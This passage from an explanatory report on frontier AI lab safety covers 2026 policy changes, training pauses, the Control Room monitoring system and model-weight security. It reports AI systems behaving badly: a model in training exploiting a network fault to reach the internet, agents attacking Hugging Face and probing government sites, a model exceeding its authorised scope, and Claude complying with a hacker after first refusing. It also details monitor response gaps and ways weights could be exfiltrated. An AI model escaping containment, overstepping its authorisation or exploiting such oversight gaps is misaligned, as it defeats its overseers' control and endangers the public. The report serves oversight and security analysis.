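Some experts praised the revision's clearer categories and its attention to models that might evade safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was broadly pleased with it but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He pointed out that OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had extra training in dangerous subjects.

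The most disputed addition allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires for its own models if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

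OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. A criminal whom ChatGPT refuses could use the rival's model instead. This is logical for a single company, but less so if several companies adopt the same rule. Suppose, on an invented scale, that three labs have safeguards rated 9, 9 and 3. The two careful labs could each drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. Each might honestly judge that its change made little difference, but a criminal would then have three weakly protected models to choose from. If the third lab later improved or withdrew its model, the clause would not oblige the others to return to 9.

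Anthropic has also withdrawn promises. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, but without the detailed warning tests for ASL-4 that it had promised. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company called the 2023 policy outdated, pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked, and said its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4.

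That release is evidence for both sides, because Anthropic applied the stronger protections that its policy required for the current level but had abandoned a rule about preparing for the next one. Anthropic didn't mention the abandoned rule in the policy's main version history. It discussed the change only in a marked-up copy linked from the same page.

In version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

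Both labs therefore justify weaker rules by pointing to their rivals. The argument is sound if a rival really is close behind and more careless. But the lab making that judgement benefits from concluding that this is true, and every lab can make the same argument about the others.

The change also makes the staff's job harder. Under the old pledge, an evaluator who showed that the safeguards were inadequate could point to what the company had promised to do next. Under the new policy, executives can accept the finding and still cite competition as a reason not to pause. Evaluators who are experts in biology or hacking may have little to add to an argument about how far ahead a rival is.

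### Decisions to slow down

Both labs nevertheless slowed or restricted their own work several times in 2026. Earlier models had rarely come close enough to the highest thresholds to test the old promises, so the labs could loosen their rules and still show more restraint than before in the same year.

The rules probably had the most influence on the decisions about Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced the preliminary finding that led to the partial pause in work on the model, a day after reaching it. The company also slowed the model's development, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. The later limits on access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions also fit the framework, which lists restricting access to trusted users as a safeguard.

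This is fairly strong evidence, because OpenAI had defined the threshold more than a year earlier and acted as soon as its tests suggested that Astra might have crossed it. But the company didn't follow the 2025 wording exactly. For a Critical model, the policy required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI instead announced a slowdown and a partial pause, though it could reasonably reply that it hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was Critical.

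OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. Staff had defined the danger in time but apparently had not finished the rules for dealing with it.

The training pause that OpenAI disclosed the same day has two possible causes. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new urgency to the July attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and to the evidence about Astra. Outsiders can't tell whether either alone would have led to the pause. OpenAI's response also included new monitoring with a computing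 overhead of about 20 percent, which is a lot for a company that is short of chips.

An incident on 20 September prompted the next pause. A model in training exploited a fault in the system that translates web addresses and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that it resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI's explanation is convincing because the remedy closely matches the fault. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier episodes in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, so political pressure may have made a long stop easier to justify.

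When safeguards fail, the framework generally requires OpenAI to check the evidence and review whether they are still sufficient. That is much less than an 11-day pause, although the framework also requires adequate safeguards for Critical models throughout development. Safety staff had a more direct role in the pause. A monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Without people to build the monitor and respond to its alerts, OpenAI might not have known it had a reason to pause.

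OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later gave the model as an example of the company holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

If the newspaper's account is right, the testers' finding stopped the release. The finding also fits the framework, which lets staff defend a powerful model by showing that it reliably follows instructions. But the decision became public just eight days after the September escape, when releasing a model that exceeded its instructions would have been especially embarrassing. A similar result a year earlier might not have stopped a launch. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision delayed an improved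 model for customers but didn't end the series.

Anthropic's clearest example is a delay it disclosed in its October 2026 prospectus for a planned share sale. The company put off the initial training of a new advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, The Indian Express reports. A company can face legal action over false statements in a prospectus, so there is little reason to doubt that the delay happened. Anthropic also warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and let competitors get ahead.

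The motive is less certain. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, Anthropic wanted to protect its intellectual property as well as the model's weights. Theft of a frontier model would endanger the public, but it would also badly hurt shareholders, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have made the same choice. Neither newspaper attributes the delay to the scaling policy. The delay is good evidence that security concerns can hold up a training run, but weaker evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice profit for safety.

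Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. Like OpenAI's pause in September, this was a response to incidents. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow its overall progress only if the rest of the industry does too.

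### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that frontier training runs should need a safety case to continue. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. AI developers have usually tested a finished model and checked whether any result was alarming. With a safety case, they have to show why it is safe enough to continue, and a missing test counts against them.

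The proposal also moves the decision earlier. OpenAI's original framework concentrated on release, but the Hugging Face attack and the September escape both happened before the models involved were released. By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before it moved to outside customers. During training, when staff know least about a model's alignment, they rely mainly on isolation and monitoring.

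OpenAI enforces part of this through software called Control Room. Every research job has its own identifier, and the system running the model requests permission before producing each answer. Any job in which the model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. If someone orders a stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds, and if Control Room itself fails, all model requests are blocked until it recovers, according to The Insider.

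In the September incident, the alarm took up to 15 minutes and a person started looking at it three minutes later. With another 35 seconds for the shutdown, the model could have more than 18 minutes to act, plus the time the person needs to decide. Anyone writing a safety case would therefore have to show that the model couldn't do serious damage in that time, or that an automatic monitor would stop it sooner. OpenAI lets its monitoring models order a stop themselves, which removes the wait for a person but raises the question of how often those models miss something.

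This requires threat modellers to list what could go wrong in each run, engineers to isolate the computers and measure how quickly the alarms work, and red-teamers to attack the isolation. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be separated from. Other staff have to write the argument, check it for errors and revise it whenever the model or its tools change. Responders have to be on duty for as long as training lasts.

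Reviewing the cases may be the hardest job. The people who write a case usually want the run to continue, and AI agents can produce persuasive arguments faster than anyone can check them. A reviewer needs enough technical knowledge to find the weak step and enough independence to reject the case while expensive chips sit idle. OpenAI says its judgements "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee, but it is unclear which cases must go to either body.

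## Information security: analyses of how model weights could be stolen

A lab's release rules apply only to copies of a model that the lab controls. Someone who steals the weights can ignore the rules, so much of the lab's other safety work depends on its security team.

### What a thief gains

Running a frontier model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (its structure before training), but may be able to work that out from the weights.

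A thief can also remove a stolen model's safeguards, as Lisa Thiergart (2025) pointed out in a talk titled *Security*, and the lab can't get the copy back. If the lab later finds a dangerous flaw, it can repair or withdraw its own model but not the stolen copy.

Theft can also shrink a cautious lab's lead over its rivals. Anthropic's scaling policy now makes a pause depend on the company having a significant lead, so if a competitor stole its best model, the company might no longer meet that condition.

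The danger of stolen weights depends on who steals them. Criminals who could never train a frontier model would become much more able to do harm. A state with its own AI companies would gain less ability but could catch up, leaving everyone less time for safety work. Stealing a model that rivals already match adds little danger in either case, and RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download.

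Some people ask why American labs should bother with security if Chinese companies are catching up. Thiergart answers that security also prevents sabotage, which becomes more tempting when two countries are nearly level and AI does much of the research. This is a good argument for a country that wants to stay ahead, but it matters for catastrophic risk mainly if sabotage could make a model less safe or if the fear of losing makes a lab less careful.

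### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six government specialists and two experts on insider threats. From these interviews and published records, they listed 38 ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. They included most of these methods because attackers had already used them. They also included a few that several experts knew of from secret operations, or that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge.

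RAND then sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and capabilities. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack method would be for each category against an ordinary technology company with basic security. If a category scored above 1 for a method, RAND included a defence against that method in the matching security level.

Only 15 of the 38 methods are conventional hacking. They include running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it by finding a less protected copy. Another seven involve physical access, from planting a device to a military takeover of the building. Five work through people, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. Five more are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. Three go through suppliers, and the last three involve eavesdropping or reaching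 a network with no outside connection.

A strong defence against one class of attack does nothing against another. For example, thieves stole the financial details of 110 million customers of Target, an American retailer, after getting into its network through the heating and air-conditioning system.

Employees can also help a thief without knowing it. RAND warns that a foreign agent can pretend to share an employee's beliefs, such as the belief that AI should advance more slowly. Labs that hire people for their concern about AI need to prepare them for this kind of approach.

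RAND's ratings are organised expert opinion. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and the researchers combined their answers by judgement instead of averaging them. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. Many state operations never become public, so the published evidence probably understates what the best attackers can do.

The ratings also date from 2024. RAND assumed that mainly states would have a large supply of previously unknown software flaws. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that somebody had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find such a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. OpenAI has since judged that Astra can find and exploit these flaws without a person guiding each step. If criminals can now get them from an AI model, a lab may need some of RAND's SL4 defences just to keep criminals out. Defenders can use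 the same models to find and repair the flaws first, so the overall effect is uncertain.

### The five levels

Each security level includes all the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Multifactor login, regular software updates, encrypted weights, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys, testing by outsiders, regular staff training |
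| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, software that lets staff use the weights without reading them, two approvals for sensitive code changes, background checks |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, guards at every entrance, a ban on phones near the weights, chips that keep the weights protected during use |
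| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely disconnected network or sealed hardware, armed guards, nobody alone with the system, very few trusted suppliers |

From SL3 on, the security team must assume that an attacker may already work at the company or control an employee's computer. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore limits how many people can work closely with the weights. Up to 100 can run their own code on them through a channel with restricted output, up to 50 can work with them freely on an isolated network, and up to 20 can make copies. Some of the experts thought that weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

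RAND also calls for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It calls for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through any one layer, two independent layers would stop three attempts in four, and four would stop 15 in 16. Real layers are seldom so independent, because one administrator may control several of them or they may all run on the same faulty chip.

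### Limiting how fast data can leave

Defenders have a natural advantage because the weights of a frontier model are so large. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, fills about 1.05 terabytes. Over a connection carrying 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy it in 84,000 seconds, or about 23 hours. If the equipment limited outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, the copy would take 1,050 days, almost three years. By then the model would probably be out of date, and the security team would have had a long time to notice the theft.

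A thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that a model can still work fairly well if each weight is stored in four bits instead of eight. Many models also consist of partly separate components, so even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. The table shows how much these shortcuts would save.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabyte a day |
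|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1,050 gigabytes | 23 hours | 1,050 days |
| A four-bit version | 525 gigabytes | 12 hours | 525 days |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 131 gigabytes | 3 hours | 131 days |

RAND therefore recommends setting the limit as if the model were at least ten times smaller. At SL4, it suggests letting out no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size each year across all connections. For this model, that is 52.5 gigabytes a year, or 144 megabytes a day. At that rate, copying the whole model would take 20 years, and copying a version one-tenth the size would take two.

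The limit also applies to the model's legitimate answers. At three kilobytes per answer, 144 megabytes a day allows about 48,000 answers, far too few for a popular chatbot. A lab could divide its customers among many machines, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit, but a thief who got into several could take a different part of the weights from each. For public services, RAND suggests sealed hardware that can run a model but cannot output its weights. Its researchers knew of no existing version and left many of the design problems open.

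The experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would disrupt little work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The example suggests both groups could be right, but about different uses. A tight limit works much better for a model used internally by a few researchers than for one that serves millions of customers.

An insider who can change the setting can defeat the limit. Raising the limit from one gigabyte a day to 100 megabits a second shortens the theft from almost three years to a day. RAND therefore wants the SL4 limit built into the hardware, for example through cables that can't carry more data. Guards and inspections then have to prevent anyone from replacing the cables.

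A limit on outbound data, even one that nobody can change, doesn't stop someone from carrying out the weights on a storage device or finding another copy elsewhere. It gives little protection to a small model, and an intruder could still use the model where it is. A rival might also copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, by training on ordinary answers that the limit lets through.

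### Ideas are harder to guard

A rival can gain a great deal by stealing the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better, even if it steals no weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's method to these insights. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. At that rate, a rival that stole 16 months' worth of ideas could reach the same performance with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise need.

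A limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect ideas, because an important one may take only a few lines of code. Ideas also exist in documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and someone can give one away in a casual conversation or a conference presentation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain such ideas. The experts they consulted thought careless or manipulated staff were a serious risk even with the least capable attackers.

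The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection, ISL1 to ISL5, that add to the protection of the weights. The first two are mostly good ordinary practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separated networks and a programme against insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 could require shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

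A lab can choose different levels of secrecy for its weights and its ideas. Strict secrecy about ideas would weaken one of the main arguments for doing safety research inside a lab, which is that other companies can copy the results. Security staff would need a way to release useful safety techniques without revealing how to build a more powerful model, but the same discovery may improve safety and make models more powerful.

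### A plan for SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort to make labs able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach that level within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirements that take longest to prepare. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion.

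Under the plan, researchers work on an outer network with no internet connection. Inside that network are weight enclaves, each in a single building, where the model is trained and run. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run there. A hardware limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attack.

That limit works only if the weights are much larger than the results the lab needs to send out. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and have not yet settled on a number. They designed the plan mainly for a lab whose models do most of their valuable work internally, on AI research, so serving millions of customers is less of a concern. A model in the enclave could send out a short experiment plan for weaker models to carry out.

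Another way to save capacity is to remove the model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. Safety staff use that reasoning to look for signs of misbehaviour, so their monitors would have to run inside the enclave too. Security engineers and alignment researchers would need to plan this together.

Thiergart and colleagues say the plan may also make it infeasible for a lab to train one model at several sites. Enclaves can't connect directly to each other, so staff would have to carry large updates between buildings on encrypted drives. The researchers have asked for other ideas.

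Some of the protection has to be in the chips. The draft requires a chip to keep its memory private even if an attacker controls the computer around it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. Manufacturers need years to add such features, so a lab that waits until it urgently needs them will get them too late.

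Two problems in particular remain unsolved. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned, so under the draft, staff would hold outside data in a separate area for screening and labs would fund research into better methods. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat but don't yet include defences designed specifically for it. Many of the defences against spies would help, although a model that writes the lab's code and runs its experiments has more opportunities to cause harm than most employees. Thiergart thinks no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but strong containment could delay its escape.

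Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, as did former security chiefs from Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. Their involvement makes it more likely that the requirements reflect how labs work, but it doesn't commit their employers to anything. According to the acknowledgments, contributors may not agree with everything in the draft.

### How secure the labs are

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced labs might be starting on SL4, while some others were much less secure. By that estimate, most labs could keep out opportunistic hackers but might not yet be able to stop a criminal syndicate or a determined employee.

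She described this as her own assessment and said the information was not public. She works with the labs' security staff, so she is better informed than most outsiders, but she also leads a project that aims to persuade labs to do more. Her estimate is well over a year old, and security at a fast-growing company can improve or fall behind in that time.

Other evidence is less precise. RAND wrote in 2024 that many organisations had already adopted many of the defences in its lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers might already follow the lowest-level practices for protecting ideas. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still described SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029.

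The labs' own labels can be confusing. The ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4 belong to Anthropic's own scale, which covers misuse as well as theft, so Anthropic isn't claiming that they reach RAND's SL3. Anthropic later delayed a training run by more than a month, which suggests that it didn't consider its existing protection good enough for the model being trained. The delay is useful evidence about the company's judgement, but outsiders can't infer a security level from it.

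A single number can also mislead, because a lab might have excellent network security but poor background checks, and a thief needs only one weak point. RAND says its benchmarks are not a certification scheme, and a company that implements every item may still have done some of them badly. The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief approve its facilities, but Thiergart and colleagues list whether this gives real assurance as an open question.

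### The people needed for each step

At SL1, one person may be enough to install updates and deal with a simple break-in. SL2 requires qualified people on call day and night, and outside testers who try to get into the company's systems.

For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is larger. At least one member should have experience carrying out or defending against state-level hacking. The lab also needs people to investigate suspicious behaviour by employees, test the building's security and attack its systems continually.

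SL4 calls for a team of about 100 people or more. At least ten should have experience with state-level attacks, and the team should be able to find unknown flaws in software used worldwide. At a lab with 3,000 employees, the 5 percent rule would already give a team of 150, so reaching SL4 might depend more on finding people with much rarer skills than on increasing headcount.

SL5 adds work outside ordinary corporate security. Engineers have to prove mathematically that critical hardware does what it should, and others have to negotiate chip designs years before delivery. The lab also needs specialists to build rooms that block electronic signals and investigators to vet staff in depth. Under the SL5 draft, the most trusted employees would be screened again every 13 months.

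The security team also needs more authority at each step. At SL4, RAND expects the team to have a real veto over decisions about networks, products and working conditions, even when a veto would be costly. This qualifies 80,000 Hours' view that securing powerful models does good however irresponsible the company is. A good engineer can encrypt files and introduce security keys at a careless lab, but can't get the lab to SL4 if executives won't accept delays and lost sales.

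### What researchers lose

Security measures slow researchers down in many small ways. At SL3, nobody has permanent access to the weights, and a sensitive action may have to wait for a security review. At SL4, a proposed change to the software that handles the weights has to wait at least 24 hours so several people can examine it. Popular machine-learning software might fail the security review because it relies on so many other programs, and the lab would then have to secure or replace it.

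Some of these security measures would make safety researchers' work harder. RAND notes that popular interpretability software gives users full access to the weights, which breaks its SL3 rules. The SL5 draft would move interpretability research into the weight enclaves, where people can't write and run code interactively. A researcher who notices something strange inside a model would have to write a new program and have it tested and signed before looking again. Interpretability often depends on following up surprises quickly, so the delay could set research back by much more than the extra hours.

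Better tools can reduce the conflict between security and productivity. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity, but they strongly agreed on the value of good basic infrastructure and confidential computing, which protects data inside the chip during processing. An engineer may improve security more by building a convenient interface that never reveals the weights than by writing another prohibition, because busy colleagues have less reason to work around the interface.

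Thiergart is also sceptical about copying government secrecy. She thinks extreme compartmentalisation would make AI companies unworkably slow, and that few engineers would agree to live next to a remote data centre. The clearance process is too slow for the industry, and the labs depend on many technical staff who aren't American citizens. She wants new vetting methods that could admit these staff.

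### Whether a company can keep out a state

Many of these measures may fail against a powerful government that is determined to get in. RAND points out that attackers have penetrated American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Some of its experts thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. At the other extreme, some thought the SL3 defences would be enough against everyone.

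RAND takes a position between these. It judges that standard products and practices can't protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state, and that SL5 will probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart likewise thinks that SL5 needs industry and government to work together, but that labs could reach SL4 without this.

A lab cannot buy some of the security it would need. Private companies can do background checks only with information they can lawfully obtain, and state privacy laws may limit how closely they monitor employees. Thiergart and colleagues say that private vetting may not be enough for SL5, however much a company spends on it. Stronger network encryption devices and trusted chip factories are also generally available only to US government agencies and contractors.

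This is a strong argument against promising complete security, but it gives labs little reason to give up on partial security. Suppose that attackers make 20 independent attempts on a lab in a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 33 percent. If better security halves the chance for each attempt, the yearly figure falls to 18 percent. A determined state may adapt and keep trying, but even the most advanced states rarely carry out their most expensive operations, and every obstacle makes them more likely to choose another target or be detected.

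Partial security also helps against non-state attackers, who are more numerous. A lab that moves from SL2 to SL3 may still be vulnerable to a major intelligence agency, but criminals and terrorists will find it much harder to steal a model they could never have built. This may be the most valuable step on the scale for reducing the risk of misuse, and a lab can take it without government help.

Government help could still come too late for a lab that has made no preparations. Officials can share intelligence or speed up vetting within months of deciding to, but they can't quickly add protected memory to installed chips or shielding to a finished data centre. Managers have to pay now for security staff to get those features into this year's designs, even though the threat may not become serious until 2028.

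## Recorded thefts, misuse and unauthorised actions by AI agents

RAND lists 38 methods a thief could use to attack a lab. The publicly known cases are more varied. Employees and outsiders have taken designs and messages from labs, spies and criminals have used the labs' models against other organisations, and in 2026 the models broke into other companies' systems during tests. No lab has confirmed, in any of the cases below, that anyone stole the weights of a closed frontier model, which the lab keeps private.

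### Employees under suspicion

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to his own cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that links them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. The files could help a company build the machines that train a frontier model, but the published descriptions don't mention a trained model among them. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded a Chinese company.

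Google questioned him in December 2023, seven months after the last upload. He told an internal investigator that he had kept the files as evidence of his work and didn't intend to leave, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. He resigned soon afterwards, and Google then learned that he had been pitching his company to investors in China. Federal agents arrested him in March 2024. An insider-threat team alerted to the first few files could have prevented most of the loss.

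In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that prosecutors hadn't proved Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

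On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of up to six months. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the US government also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). A short sentence four years after the first upload is a weak deterrent to someone who hopes to build a company on stolen designs, so labs can't rely much on the courts to prevent theft.

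OpenAI discovered a suspected case of spying much faster. On 30 September 2026, its security staff found a recorder hidden in a conference room where executives held meetings and briefed government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Investigators believe it had been there for about two days. The company used its own AI to identify an engineer as the suspect. On 5 October, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left unattended, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

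OpenAI fired the engineer and referred the case to the FBI, and federal authorities arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors haven't proved the charge in court, the engineer's lawyer denies any foreign plot, and the authorities haven't publicly established that a foreign government was involved. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in a meeting room would be more useful for stealing ideas than for stealing files, and limits on outgoing data can't protect ideas.

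### Break-ins through everyday software

*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details of how the company's technology was designed from employees' discussions of their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government.

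AI made break-ins like this quicker in 2026. In September, researchers at the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account, and from there found information about where OpenAI keeps its source code. This took them less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. They reported the problem to OpenAI, which paid them $6,500, cancelled the affected logins and restricted what such logins could access.

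TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that human researchers at a start-up called Cathedral spent several days failing to break into Anthropic, and that its AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and staff messages on Slack. Some of those messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia. Cathedral reported its findings through Anthropic's bug bounty programme in early October.

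Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the report arrived and that it had cut off access the same day. It also took the affected services offline until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. The company said Cathedral hadn't reached its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it minimised its access to data. Each has an interest in its version, because Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

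Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, examined the findings and called them serious. He thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic handles outside software suppliers. thezvi considered this the scariest of the recent hacks and pointed out that OpenAI also depends heavily on Slack.

The case is partly reassuring for security staff because, by Anthropic's account, the barriers around the model weights held even though the agents got into the company's ordinary office systems. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned that chat messages also contain important ideas, and the agents could reach those messages. The flaws were in products that Anthropic didn't write, so its engineers couldn't have repaired them and could only have limited what those products had access to.

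The evidence that nobody took any weights comes almost entirely from the companies. They have the best information, but they also have a strong reason to reassure customers and investors. They also can't report a theft they haven't noticed. Outsiders can reasonably conclude that these intruders probably didn't get the weights, but they can't conclude that nobody ever has.

### Catching attackers among the customers

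Misuse is a different problem for a lab because the attacker is a customer with a working login. In September 2025, Anthropic's staff began to suspect that somebody was using Claude to break into other organisations. They concluded that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used it to target about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded, and the hackers took login details and private data, according to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025).

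During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, told the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved the classifiers that flag malicious activity. Smith (2025) reported that when Anthropic announced the campaign in November 2025, it called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Some security researchers outside the company doubted this because they had found AI agents rather poor at automating attacks. Later models have made the claim more plausible but don't prove it.

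After the classifiers flag a conversation, investigators have to decide whether the customer is an attacker or, for example, a security professional testing an employer's systems. They also look for the group's other accounts, since a group that loses one can switch to another. Engineers can then use examples of the group's behaviour to improve the screening.

Serious attackers are so rare that even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of a lab's million accounts belong to serious attackers. A classifier that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other accounts would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so investigators would have to clear more than 1,100 customers for each attacker they found. A classifier that flagged fewer accounts would save them time but miss more attackers.

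Investigators also have to work quickly. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. At just one request a second, an attacker could make 86,400 in the day it takes an investigator to become certain. Labs can shorten this delay by letting software immediately block the most obviously dangerous requests, but the software will block legitimate customers when it is wrong.

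Starting in December 2025, a hacker used Claude for about a month to find weaknesses in Mexican government networks and automate the theft of data. Claude initially refused but eventually complied, according to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*. The security company Gambit Security revealed the case. The espionage case shows that enforcement staff can find and disrupt a sophisticated group, but neither Claude's training nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped the hacker in Mexico's case in time.

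### Customers who copy the model

Some customers break the rules through distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic ordinary user could reach, so a limit on each account would do little to stop such a campaign. Investigators have to look for groups of accounts with similar questions, matching schedules or shared payment details.

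Distillers may also exploit technical faults. thezvi reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fixed a flaw in its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, after fraudulent distillation on a massive scale. Security engineers repair faults like this, and enforcement staff find the accounts that used them.

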